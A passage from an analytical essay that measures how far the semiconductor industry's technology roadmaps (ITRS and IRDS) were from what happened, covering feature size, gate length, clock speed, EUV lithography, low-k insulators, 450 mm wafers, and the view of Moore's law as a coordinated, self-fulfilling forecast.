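Chip area accounts for nearly all the rest of the error. The planners expected memory chips to become almost eight times larger, but memory makers shrank them by more than half. The 2009 ITRS explains that DRAM is a commodity that competes on price, and makers cut the cost of a chip by fitting as many as possible on a wafer. By 2009 the committee wanted production chips to stay below 60 square millimetres, so that a printing machine could expose nine at once. The machine could expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, which is too small an area for a chip of 1,000 square millimetres.

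The planners may have based their chip sizes on demonstration chips rather than products. According to the 2009 ITRS, the first versions of memory and logic chips that companies showed at technical conferences doubled in area about every six years. The memory chips in the 1992 table double in area about every five years. Products, which had to be affordable, did not grow this way.

The table makes the same error for logic chips, forecasting an area of 1,250 square millimetres for 2007, whereas the 2009 ITRS used 260 for high-performance processors and 140 for cheaper ones. The forecasts for logic gates and SRAM cannot be compared directly with the later editions, which count transistors on a few model processors.

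The wafer-cost figures can help test the prices the table implied. At $4.00 per square centimetre, the 132-square-millimetre chip of 1992 costs $5.28 to process, or 33 cents per megabit. The 2007 chip costs $35, or about a fifth of a cent per megabit. That is a fall of roughly 28% a year, within the 25–29% that the 2009 ITRS gives as the historical rate of decline in cost per function. The planners extended the economic trend sensibly, but nobody wanted to build the chip they applied it to.

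### The later editions catch up

The 1994 roadmap changed little from its predecessor. It revised the 0.12-micrometre feature size to 0.13, kept the other feature sizes at the same dates, and added forecasts of 0.07-micrometre features and 64-gigabit memory chips for 2010. By the ITRS's later dating, the industry reached 0.07 micrometres in 2006, four years early, but the forecast date for the 64-gigabit chip had slipped to 2023 by the 2009 edition.

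According to *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, the planners noticed in their 1998 update, and confirmed in the 1999 edition, that the cycle from node to node had sped up by at least a year compared with the 1997 roadmap. They brought the 180-nanometre node forward to 1999 but left 130 nanometres in 2002, assuming that the old three-year pace would resume at once. A year later they had to bring 130 nanometres forward as well, to 2001. For the next node, they considered scenarios of 100 nanometres in 2005, 100 nanometres in 2004 and 90 nanometres in 2004. They built the 2000 tables on the fastest scenario, but all three returned to three years per node after 2001.

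Intel's Paolo Gargini, a member of the roadmap committee, wrote in *The 2002 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS)* that the historical three years per node had lately become two. Companies competed to beat the published dates, which may have sped up the cycle. The size of the speedup depends on which dates are used. The industry took three steps in the six years after 1995 by the dates in use in 2001, or two years per node, but four steps in ten years by the dates in the 2009 edition, or two and a half years per node.

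Readers who measured drift in 1999 could already have seen the forecasts for feature size and memory diverging. The predicted year for 0.10 micrometres had moved from 2007 in the 1992 table to 2005 in the 1999 edition, a drift of about −0.3. Over the same period, the predicted year for the 16-gigabit chip had moved from 2007 to 2011, a drift of about 0.6. It slipped another six years between 1999 and 2009, again a drift of 0.6. A reader who assumed that this drift would continue would have had a better forecast for memory than any edition offered.

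In 2001 the planners chose three years per node over the recent two, and so departed from the trend in a way that allows a comparison with plain extrapolation:

| Half-pitch (nm) | Two years per node | Three years per node (2001 edition) | Date in the 2009 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 |
| 65 | 2005 | 2007 | mid-2007 |
| 45 | 2007 | 2010 | 2010 (expected) |

The planners' forecasts were more accurate than an extrapolation of the recent trend at every step, but much of their advantage comes from the starting point. If both methods start from the middle of 2002, when 130 nanometres arrived according to the 2009 edition, the trend's two years per node is too fast by exactly as much as the planners' three years is too slow. The result also applies only to DRAM. The half-pitch of flash memory and of processors kept to a two-year cycle, which the committee expected in 2009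 to last until 2010 for flash and 2013 for processors. The 2001 edition is therefore only weak evidence that the experts improved on the trend.

### When node names stopped measuring anything

Claims that the roadmap held into the 2020s usually rest on node names, whose numbers have kept falling on a regular schedule. The names once referred to the half-pitch of DRAM. Even then, processor gates were shorter than the name suggested, because makers could etch a gate narrower than they had printed it. For example, *Enhancing Gate Control and Mitigating Short Channel Effects* (2025) cites a 2003 conference paper on a "90nm" production process with 45-nanometre gates.

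Transistor gates are now much longer than the process name suggests. *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* (All About Industries) dates the change to about the 22- and 28-nanometre generations, after which the number matches no structure on the chip. The same number can also mean different things at different companies. Intel's "10 nm" process was closer in density to the "7 nm" processes of TSMC and Samsung than to their "10 nm" processes.

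The dimensions of a current "2 nm" chip are much larger than its name suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* reports figures from imec, a Belgian chip research centre. In this generation the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, is about 48 nanometres, compared with 50 in Intel's competing 18A process. A standard circuit cell is 132 nanometres high and has room for six parallel wires, which gives 22 nanometres per wire, or a half-pitch of 11. Under the ITRS's original definition, a "2 nm" chip would therefore be at roughly an 11-nanometre node.

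IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) notes that manufacturers have not agreed on how to name nodes, and it labels each generation by its gate pitch, its tightest wiring pitch and its number of stacked layers. Every two to three years, a new node now has to deliver gains such as 15% more speed, 30% less energy per switching operation and 30% less chip area. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) likewise describes the aim as continued progress in power, performance, area and cost.

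### Gate lengths stalled

Gate length is a better test than node names, because the roadmaps continued to predict it in nanometres. The 2009 ITRS had just revised its gate lengths with the help of two firms that take apart and analyse commercial chips. The committee slowed the trend to 3.8 years for each reduction to 0.7, and projected this path for microprocessors:

| Year | 2009 | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
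|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate length (nm) | 29 | 22 | 18 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 7.4 |

This section uses the 2023 IRDS figures tabulated in *How to Identify Suitable Gate Dielectrics for Transistors based on Two-Dimensional Semiconductors* (Knobloch, Smets and colleagues, 2025) as the outcome. The IRDS gives a gate length of 14 nanometres for the "2 nm" generation of 2025, and 12 nanometres for both 2031 and 2037. These are roadmap values for typical chips, not measurements of particular products, but the planners wrote the 2025 figures only two years ahead.

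The 14-nanometre gate was due in 2017 and arrived in about 2025, eight years late on a forecast made eight years ahead, which is a relative slip of 1.0. This happened even though the committee had already slowed its trend to fit the data. The later values look worse. The 10.7-nanometre gate due in 2020 is at least six years late, and if the 2023 IRDS is right, the industry will still not have reached it in 2037.

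Physics explains much of the stall. A shorter gate loses control over the current beneath it unless the silicon channel is also made thinner. Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, calculate that a silicon channel 4.5 nanometres thick works down to a gate length of about 12 nanometres. Gates much shorter than 10 nanometres would need channels thinner than 3 nanometres, in which electrons move less freely and more of them leak through by quantum tunnelling. The 2020 IRDS had also expected gate length to level off at around 12 nanometres and gate pitch at 38. The electrical contact beside the gate needs about 14 of those 38 nanometres, so a shorter gate would save little space anyway.

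In 2024, however, Intel's engineers built silicon transistors with gates as short as 6 nanometres, and Intel's *Systems Foundry for the AI Era* reports that they performed very well. This demonstration met the ITRS forecast of 7.4 nanometres for 2024 on time. But the ITRS dates refer to production, and Xi and colleagues see significant manufacturing complexity as an obstacle to that.

Processor makers have fallen behind the 2009 ITRS projections on both wiring and gates, though much further on gates. The ITRS expected the half-pitch of a processor's wires to reach 11.9 nanometres in 2020 and 10.6 in 2021. Imec's figures for today's chips imply a half-pitch of 11 nanometres, which is about four years late, a relative slip of a little under 0.4.

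Between the "90 nm" process of 2003 and the "2 nm" chips of 2025, the number in the process name shrank by a factor of 45, but the gate length shrank by a factor of only about three. The gap is set to widen with imec's planned A2 node, for which Xi and colleagues design their transistors. Its name stands for two ångströms, or 0.2 nanometres, a tenth of today's figure. The node has a gate length of 10 nanometres, and its gate pitch is 36 nanometres, only a quarter less than today's.

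Node names reaching the market on schedule would not show that the roadmap held, because each new node now shrinks circuits less than it once did. In the ITRS's original scheme, each node halved the area of a circuit. In 2020 the IRDS forecast that the area of a complete chip design would shrink by an average of only 20% per node until 2025, short of its own 30% goal. At that rate, halving the area takes about three nodes. Manufacturers now typically introduce a new generation every three years, according to Tom's Hardware, so a halving that took two or three years around 2000 would take about nine.

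## Chips: the forecasts of clock speed, lithography, insulators and wafer size

The planners who were slightly too cautious about feature size also set dates for advances in clock speed, lithography, wire insulation and wafer size. They made errors of about a decade or more in each area, nearly all because they were too optimistic.

### Clock speed

A processor works in steps, and its clock frequency is the number of steps per second. Engineers give it in gigahertz (GHz), or billions per second. Young (2005), in *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, lists a clock of 0.1 GHz for 1991 and one of 2.0 GHz for 2001, a growth of about 35% a year. The on-chip clock table in the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) continues the rise at a slower 21% a year. Its values appear here beside those of three other editions, with the 1999 figures taken from the reprint in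 *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*:

| Year | 1999 edition (GHz) | 2001 edition | 2005 edition | 2007 edition | Fast standard processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.8 | 1.7 | – | – | 2.0 |
| 2005 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | about 4 |
| 2014 | 13.5 | – | 28.4 | 7.9 | 4 to 5 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | 4 to 5 |

The early forecasts of clock speed were fairly accurate. The 1999 edition's forecasts for 2001 and 2005 were both slightly too low. The 2001 edition forecast 4.0 GHz for 2004, and Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November of that year. Clock speeds then nearly stopped rising. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) notes that almost ten years later, no standard commercial processor had doubled that speed.

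As of 2026, no processor on sale runs at 9 GHz. The 2001 edition forecast 11.5 GHz for 2010, which makes that forecast at least 16 years late, a relative slip of at least 1.8. The 2005 edition forecast 15.1 GHz for the same year, and its relative slip is at least 3.2.

The planners published the 2005 edition a year after clocks had stalled, yet they raised the forecast for 2010 by 31% and the one for 2016 by 38%. Even their figure for 2005 was 37% above the fastest processor on Young's list. A footnote in the ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) suggests why. The planners calculated clock speed from the speed of a single transistor, assuming that each clock cycle takes as long as 12 inverters (the simplest logic circuits) switching one after another. In their model this delay shrank by 14.7% a year, so clock speed grew by 17.2% a year (1 ÷ (1 − 0.147) = 1.172). The calculation did not include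 the speeds of processors on sale or the heat they gave off.

### Heat and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage in the same proportion. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to fill), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If all lengths and the voltage fall to 0.7 of their old values, the capacitance also falls to 0.7, and the transistor switches fast enough for the clock to rise by a factor of 1/0.7. The power per transistor becomes 0.7 × 0.49 ÷ 0.7 = 0.49 of what it was. Its area also shrinks to 0.49, so a square millimetre of chip runs faster but gets no hotter. This is Dennard scaling. If the voltage stays where it is, the power per transistor doesn't fall at all, and the heat from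 each square millimetre doubles with every generation.

The voltage could not keep falling, because a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off. To stay fast at a lower voltage, it needs a lower threshold, the voltage at which it turns on, and each tenth of a volt off the threshold multiplies the leakage roughly tenfold. Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate once that layer was only a few atoms thick. Engineers fixed this second leak with a new gate insulator. The 2001 edition forecast that low-power chips might need one by around 2005, and Intel began selling chips with one in 2007. Engineers found no comparable fix for the first leak, which depends mainly on temperature.

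The clock forecast in the 2001 tables depended heavily on lower voltage. From 2001 to 2016, the clock was to rise 17-fold while the supply voltage of fast processors fell from 1.1 to 0.4 volts. Switching power scales with clock speed and the square of voltage, so it should have risen by a factor of about 2.3 (17 × (0.4/1.1)²). This closely matches the power allowance in the same edition, which rises 2.2 times, from 130 to 288 watts. But if the voltage falls only to 0.8 volts, the 2007 edition's figure for 2016, the same chip at the same clock would need about 1,200 watts, not counting leakage.

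Readers could have anticipated this by comparing the voltage forecasts in successive editions. In 2001 the planners expected fast processors to reach 0.5 volts by 2013. In 2005 they put it beyond 2018, and in 2007 beyond 2022, so the expected date slipped by more than 1.5 years for each year that passed. Yet in 2005 they also raised the clock forecast. For 2010 they now assumed 1.0 volt instead of 0.6 and 15.1 GHz instead of 11.5, which multiplies the switching power of a given circuit by 3.6.

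The ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007) kept the 17% annual trend for individual transistors but cut forecast growth in clock speed to 8% a year, citing the recent slowdown and a limit of 200 watts per chip. The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2011) cut it again, to 4%. Clock speed doubles in a little over four years at 17% annual growth, in nine years at 8% and in about 18 at 4%. By 2007 the planners expected computers to keep improving through better chip architecture and software instead. For someone who cared about total computing power rather than clock speed, the loss was much smaller than the table of frequencies suggests.

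### What the industry knew about the limit

Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage does not scale. In 1999 Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research, showed a conference a chart comparing the heat density of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. So engineers knew about the problem well before it stopped clock speeds from rising. But in April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, Intel's chief technology officer, still forecast 30 GHz by 2010, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The trend in Young's figures gives a similar result, since 2.0 GHz growing at 35% a year for nine more years reaches about 30 GHz.

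The roadmap did fairly well compared with the plain trend. It forecast 11.5 GHz for 2010, which was about three times too high, while the trend gave a figure more than seven times too high. In 2001 the planners explained that clock speeds could no longer double with every generation, partly because designers were running out of ways to divide a calculation into shorter steps. They added a cap on total power as a reason only in 2007.

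One likely reason for the delay is that the industry had overcome this problem before. In slides on processor design, Naffziger (2006) names power limits as one reason clock speeds had levelled off near 4 GHz, but recalls that chip makers had twice overcome such limits by changing the type of transistor. The planners knew of the limit and may have expected the industry to overcome it a third time. That was reasonable given the record up to then, but they did not include a probability for it in their tables.

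The 1999 edition had a second clock row, for signals that cross the whole chip. It rises from 1.2 GHz in 1999 to only 3.6 GHz in 2014, about 8% a year, and ends close to the speed processors actually reached. The planners projected slow growth in that row because long wires delay signals, not because of heat, so its accuracy is partly luck. They dropped it from the headline tables in 2001.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

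Lithography machines print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The smallest half-pitch they can print is

k × λ ÷ NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens gathers, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure. Finer circuits therefore need shorter wavelengths or wider lenses. From the early 2000s the most advanced machines used ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that.

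Forecasts that ordinary optical printing was about to end are much older than EUV. Semiconductor Engineering traces them back to 1977, citing a 1995 paper by the economist Rebecca Henderson on the method's "unexpectedly long old age". According to Spencer and Seidel, a planning workshop in 1987–88 considered X-rays for printing 0.35-micrometre features, and nobody there foresaw that the existing mercury-lamp machines could print them. The industry did not decide to use those machines for such features until 1994. In that year's roadmap, the lithography group predicted a later move away from optical methods but had no preferred replacement.

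EUV became the favourite. Around 2001 planners treated it as a candidate for the 45-nanometre node, which the 2001 edition dates to 2010. By the middle of the decade its likeliest starting point had moved to 32 nanometres, dated 2013, and by the end of the decade to 22 nanometres, dated 2016. These dates are less firm than the figures in the clock table, because the ITRS listed several competing methods for each node without committing to one. Volume production with EUV began in about 2019, roughly nine years late on a forecast made nine years ahead, which is a relative slip of 1.0. The expected date also moved later by about three years for every four that passed, a drift of 0.75. Speakers at an industry panel in April 2014 were still joking about the delay, and one of them, Adam Brand of the equipment maker Applied Materials, remembered a 2002 presentation that called EUV the next big thing.

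Most of the delay came from the light source. Nearly every material absorbs EUV, including glass and air, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, and after ten reflections less than 3% is left, so a production machine needs a very powerful source. The usual way to make the light is to fire a laser at tiny drops of molten tin, tens of thousands of times a second. Early sources were so weak that a machine could print only a few wafers an hour. No other source could replace them, and factories had little use for the rest of the machine until the sources improved.

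Chip makers kept shrinking features without EUV by using immersion lithography, which fills the gap between lens and wafer with water. Light bends more in water than in air, which allows a numerical aperture of about 1.35 instead of 0.93. With 193-nanometre light and k at 0.25, this lowers the resolution limit from 52 nanometres to 36. For finer patterns, manufacturers printed a layer in two or more passes, each with half of the lines or fewer. By 2007 the ITRS measurement group was already warning that double patterning would require much tighter alignment between the passes.

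The 2005 ITRS shows how hard it was to pick the right lithography method, even late in the process. Its chapter on factories describes the "rapid introduction of new equipment" as a problem, citing EUV and machines using 157-nanometre light. EUV took another 14 years to reach volume production, and the 157-nanometre machines never reached it.

### Insulators between the wires

A signal in a chip's wiring is delayed by the wire's resistance multiplied by its capacitance. The capacitance depends on the dielectric constant, written k or κ, of the insulator around the wire. This constant is 1 for a vacuum and 3.9 for silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator. Replacing silicon dioxide with a "low-k" insulator of 3.0 cuts the delay by 23%, and an insulator of 2.0 would cut it by 49%. Low-k insulators also save power by lowering the capacitance, C, in C × V² × f.

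Shrinking a chip makes this more urgent. The lecture slides *CMOS VLSI Design* explain that short wires get faster as they shrink, though not quite as much as transistors, while wires that span the chip get slower. A signal can no longer cross the chip within one clock cycle.

In 2001 the planners wrote that manufacturers would adopt insulators "of progressively lower dielectric constant", with values of about 2 to 3. They repeated the sentence and the range in 2005 and 2007, and in 2011 they kept the sentence but dropped the range. The more detailed wiring tables gave years for particular values, and successive editions moved the same values to later years.

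The industry reached the upper end of the range quickly. Glass with added carbon, at about 3, went into production in the first years of the decade, and later versions reached roughly 2.5. Progress then slowed sharply, and a value of 2.0 has not become standard in volume production. The 2001 sentence gives no year, but the edition's horizon was 2016. Even if the target date is taken to be 2016, the lower end of the range is at least ten years late, a relative slip of at least 0.67.

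The obstacle was as much mechanical as electrical. The practical way to lower the dielectric constant below about 2.5 is to fill the material with tiny pores, because air has a constant of almost exactly 1. But the pores weaken the film, which has to survive polishing, etching, cutting and soldering. In the 2005 edition, the packaging group's list of difficulties included the need for insulators that resist fracture better, ways of testing chips without damaging the layers beneath, and new methods of cutting wafers that contain "ultra low κ" materials.

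Designers had other ways to reduce signal delay. The delay of a plain wire grows with the square of its length, but if they place amplifiers along it, the delay grows only in proportion to the length. They can also add layers of wiring, which makes room for wider, faster wires for important signals. The 2001 edition forecast at most nine layers for 2007, whereas the 2007 edition lists 11 for that year. Poor insulators were probably only one reason for the extra layers. Still, manufacturers had little reason to risk a fragile material when they had these alternatives and lowering the dielectric constant from 2.5 to 2.0 would cut delay by only another 20%.

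### Wafers of 400 and 450 millimetres

Manufacturers make chips on round silicon wafers and then cut them apart. A larger wafer holds more chips and needs only a little more handling, so each chip should be cheaper. Increasing the diameter from 200 to 300 millimetres, or from 300 to 450, multiplies the area by 2.25.

The 1992 table gives a wafer diameter of 200 millimetres until 1995, "200/400" in 1998 and "200-400" from 2001 onwards. No manufacturer has adopted 400-millimetre wafers. If the 1998 entry counts as a forecast, it is at least 28 years late, with a relative slip of at least 4.7. That is a harsh reading, since the entry allows for 400-millimetre wafers without excluding 200-millimetre ones, and the later range happens to include the 300 millimetres that the industry chose.

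The 1994 roadmap specified 300-millimetre wafers for the feature sizes of 0.18 and 0.13 micrometres, due in 2001 and 2004. Factories began switching to this size in 2001, on schedule. By 2011, 300-millimetre wafers accounted for half of the industry's capacity by area, according to that year's ITRS.

For the next step, to 450 millimetres, the roadmaps gave these dates:

| Edition | First production on 450 mm wafers | Slip by 2026 (years) | Relative slip |
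|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2014 | at least 12 | at least 0.8 |
| 2001 | 2013 | at least 13 | at least 1.1 |
| 2005 | 2012 | at least 14 | at least 2.0 |
| 2011 | 2015–2016 | at least 10 | at least 2.0 |

Until 2005 the expected date was moving closer, so readers had no warning from changes in the date. The text around the tables was more useful. In 2005 the factory group listed the timing of the change as uncertain and doubted whether companies could reuse their buildings and equipment at an affordable cost. The committee also described 2012 as the year by which the industry would need the larger wafers, which is a requirement rather than a prediction that anyone would pay for them.

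By 2011 the plan looked more solid. Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries had formed a joint programme, the Global 450mm Consortium, and leading companies had announced pilot lines for 2013–14. The committee still hedged by adding a separate row that showed 300-millimetre production continuing until 2026. At the 2014 panel, two speakers doubted that the plan would be economically viable. The consortium wound down around the beginning of 2017, and no factory makes chips on 450-millimetre wafers today.

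The panel mainly argued that about 80% of the cost of processing a wafer came from machines that work through it area by area. A lithography machine, for instance, exposes one small field after another, so a 450-millimetre wafer, with 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, takes about 2.25 times as long. If these costs grow in proportion to area and the other 20% stays fixed, the larger wafer costs 0.8 × 2.25 + 0.2 = 2.0 times as much to process, and the cost per chip falls by only 11%. The 2005 edition had set a target reduction of more than 30% for the earlier change from 200 to 300 millimetres.

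Equipment makers would have had to redesign nearly every machine in the factory for that small gain. Very few companies could have bought the new machines, because a new chip factory already cost more than $3 billion in 2005, up from about $50 million in the 1980s. The suppliers would have paid most of the development costs, while the savings would have gone to a few customers. In 2005 the committee had called for chip makers and suppliers to cooperate in finding "appropriate funding mechanisms", but they never found one that lasted.

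### Why these items were late and feature size was not

The feature-size rows forecast a result that the industry could reach in different ways. When EUV was late, manufacturers kept shrinking circuits by using water immersion and repeated exposures. The forecasts for EUV, low-k insulators and 450-millimetre wafers were for specific methods, and a method can be late even when the result it was meant to produce arrives on time. EUV's delay therefore disrupted the roadmap as a whole much less than its relative slip of 1.0 suggests.

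Clock speed was also a result, but every way of raising it met the same limit. The planners extended a trend that had depended on falling voltage, and by 2005 their own voltage figures showed that the fall was ending. EUV faced no such fundamental limit and eventually worked, but it was late because the machine needed one component that was not ready and had no substitute. The engineering for 450-millimetre wafers was probably manageable, but no company would pay for it alone, and the joint programme did not last.

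Smaller savings and fewer companies to share the expense are a more likely explanation for the failure of the 450-millimetre plan than high cost alone. The change to 300 millimetres was also expensive and required a whole industry to move together. A reader of a roadmap can check in advance who would have to pay for a milestone and what they would get for it.

These four cases are well-known misses, chosen for that reason, and their slips cannot serve as an average for everything in the chip roadmaps.

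## How a published date can bring about its own fulfilment

The readers of a chip roadmap include the companies that decide whether its dates come true. If a supplier has a machine ready in 2004 because the planners wrote 2004, the forecast was right partly because they published it. This coordination effect, the part of a roadmap's success that comes from firms acting on the published date, may explain why the feature-size forecasts were so accurate. If so, their accuracy is weaker evidence that a committee of experts can foresee when a technology will arrive.

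### Why one firm's investment depends on another's

The suppliers that a chip maker relies on also depend on one another. For example, a company cannot sell a light-sensitive coating if nobody builds the exposure machine it is designed for. The historian Cyrus Mody argues in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that coordination mattered more as chip makers cut back their own long-range research. Intel prospered early on by leaving such research to companies like IBM and RCA. As other firms copied Intel, the work moved to equipment makers, universities, consortia and governments, which depend on one another but cannot fully see what the others are doing.

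A two-firm game with invented payoffs shows what a published date can change. If both firms invest in the new generation, each gains 4. A firm that invests alone loses 2, and a firm that stays out gets 0 whatever the other does. Each cell of the table lists the machine builder's payoff first.

| | Chip maker invests | Chip maker stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Machine builder invests | 4, 4 | −2, 0 |
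| Machine builder stays out | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If a firm thinks the other will invest with probability p, it expects to gain

4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2

by investing, which is positive when p is greater than 1/3. Suppose that each firm puts the chance at 0.25. Investing then has an expected loss of 0.5, so both stay out, and each has confirmed the other's doubts. Now an industry committee publishes a date, and each firm raises its estimate to 0.5. The expected loss becomes an expected gain of 1, both firms invest, and the new generation can arrive. The date made the engineering no easier and left every payoff as it was. Both outcomes are also stable, because once the two firms are investing, or staying out, neither gains by changing its mind alone.

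The condition is harder to meet when more firms have to take part. Suppose an investment pays only if ten other firms also invest, and they decide independently. The chance that all ten invest must still be above 1/3, so each must be about 90% likely to invest. At 80% each, the chance of all ten investing is only 11%, and a firm that invests expects to lose about 1.4. If the ten always made the same decision, 80% would be more than enough. A shared date can therefore help by making firms' decisions more correlated, as well as by making each firm more confident.

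Firms also need to agree on the year. If a supplier spends $100 million and is ready two years before its customers, interest at 10% adds $21 million to its costs before it can sell anything.

A date only has this effect if firms believe it. In the two-firm game, neither firm has a reason to lie, because a company that plans to stay out gains nothing by pretending otherwise. Real chip makers may have a reason, since they benefit when suppliers develop machines, including ones the chip makers might never buy. The roadmap's organisers put customers and suppliers in the same working groups, which gave each side a chance to question the other. The groups also brought competitors together to discuss timetables, which can break competition law. Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, thinks a 1984 law giving American research consortia a partial exemption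 was important in making the roadmap feasible.

The same mechanism can also turn a short delay into a long one. If a missed date lowers each firm's estimate from 0.5 back to 0.25, investing is no longer profitable.

### Rivals who try to beat the date

Coordination explains why a technology might arrive on its date, but the feature sizes in the 1992 table mostly came early. Moore's (2006) explanation, in *Moore's Law at 40*, is that once companies fully recognised the pace of one generation every three years, they began moving to one every two years "to get a bit ahead of the competition". He considers this a strong example of how awareness of such trends has driven the industry.

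Moore reasons that chip makers are in effect selling silicon by area. The price of finished silicon has stayed at around a billion dollars an acre, or about $25 per square centimetre, for as long as he has been in the business. A company one generation behind needs twice the area for the same circuit, and its product is usually slower.

Suppose two chip makers each earn 5 if both keep to three years per generation. If one moves to two years, it earns 6 and the other earns 1, and if both move, each earns 3. Whatever its rival does, a company earns more by speeding up (6 instead of 5, or 3 instead of 1), so both speed up and earn less than they would have at the old pace. Flamm describes the industry in similar terms. Companies kept to the Moore's law timetable probably because they expected all their competitors to do so, even if a different schedule would have been more profitable for everyone.

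In principle, a roadmap could also slow an industry down, because two competing companies would both prefer to hold each other to a three-year cycle. Flamm raises this concern about the ITRS editions from around 2000, in which competitors worldwide jointly called for a slower cycle later in the decade and for memory chips to quadruple in capacity every four years instead of three. There may have been good technical reasons for the change, but Flamm warns that governments might have to reconsider the line between cooperation and collusion. However, the ITRS had no way to punish a company that went faster.

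### Who or what set the pace

IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy and "an ongoing act of creation" by engineers and companies. Historians broadly agree that keeping it going took work, but they disagree about whose work mattered most. David Brock, who edited a book for the law's 40th anniversary, wrote that it "has not and will not happen of its own accord". In Mody's summary of the argument, Moore's law resembles an act of Congress in that the industry's leading institutions agreed to maintain it because a common target was useful to all of them.

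Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, gives Intel a much larger role. In this account, Moore designed his law as a tool to push his engineers, sell Fairchild's and then Intel's chips, and outcompete other firms. Intel could keep to the law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it across the industry. They then set up the national and international roadmaps to control the direction and speed of innovation. Lécuyer concludes that this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

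Lécuyer's account fits the known roles of the people involved, since Moore chaired the committee behind the 1992 roadmap and Intel's Gargini helped to run its successors. Moore's own recollections support only part of it. He says he wanted his 1965 article to show that integrated circuits would lead to much cheaper products. His company was selling these circuits, and customers still distrusted them. But he also says he never expected his extrapolation to be precise and that the industry did not at first analyse its pace explicitly. The sales motive is therefore well supported, but the extrapolation more likely became a deliberate management tool later, although Moore had reasons to describe his own part modestly.

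Intel had planned its 10-nanometre process for about 2016 but did not reach volume production until 2019. TSMC and Samsung still brought out new generations during the delay, which suggests that by then, at least, the industry's pace did not depend on Intel.

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, disagrees with both historians. Mody reports Kelly's view that the trend lies in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. One point in Kelly's favour is that Moore drew his first line through chips from 1959 to 1965, before anyone could have been following his law. The 53 cost records that Farmer and Lafond collected also include technologies, such as solar modules, that improved steadily for decades, mostly without anything like the ITRS.

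An episode from 1975 supports Kelly too. Moore had calculated that almost half of the growth in complexity came from cleverer design and that this source was running out. He still expected the yearly doubling to last another five years, because Intel was developing a dense new type of memory, the charge-coupled device. These memories turned out to lose data when stray radiation hit them, and the pace slowed immediately despite the confidence at the top of Intel. Moore also predicted in 1975 that silicon wafers would continue to grow, and a colleague later pointed out that his trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000. Companies had no reason to make that forecast come true, and the wafers the industry adopted around then were about 12 inches across.

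The strong version of Kelly's view does not easily explain the 1990s, when the time between generations fell although the material was still silicon. Physics and the available inventions seem to limit how fast the industry can move, and companies can choose how close to that limit they go. Mody's own comparison with the laws of supply and demand allows for both influences.

### A law with several versions

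A prophecy can fulfil itself only if it is specific, and Moore's law often has not been. Its doubling time has been given as 12, 18 and 24 months, which over a decade would multiply the number of components by 1,024, 102 and 32 respectively. A law that allows all three is hard to prove wrong, and as Mody notes, people have continually reformulated it to keep it accurate.

Flamm and Moore disagree about whether the 1975 forecast was too low or too high. Flamm calls it excessively pessimistic, because DRAM capacity went on quadrupling every three years. Moore says it would have been much more accurate without the five extra years of yearly doubling, which means it was too high. Both can be right, because memory lagged behind the forecast until 1990 and then overtook it. Moore forecast a doubling every year until 1980 and every two years after that, which gives a 181-fold increase by 1985 and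 a 5,800-fold increase by 1995. At the DRAM rate, the increase is 102-fold by 1985 and about 10,000-fold by 1995.

The early data also look smoother than the industry's record. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he plotted only products close to the limit of what factories could make, and designers produced few of those in that period. This selection was reasonable for showing what was possible. But when Robert Noyce, who co-founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph for a wider audience in 1977, he didn't mention how the chips had been selected, and readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth.

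Processors fell short of the roadmap's headline rate. Kyu points out that the early planners aimed for a fourfold increase every three years, while the industry achieved a doubling every two. Over 15 years, that is 181-fold growth instead of 1,024-fold. The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy is easier to defend for the dates of individual generations, because the planners had to commit to a year.

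### SEMATECH and the faster cycle

American chip makers set up the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when they had fallen behind Japanese companies in manufacturing. The US Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget. SEMATECH accepted only American members, and in 1988 turned away Japan's NEC, which had a factory in the United States. According to Flamm, the consortium changed direction several times before adopting a new long-range plan in 1992 that put more emphasis on shortening the time between technology generations. The first national roadmap appeared that year.

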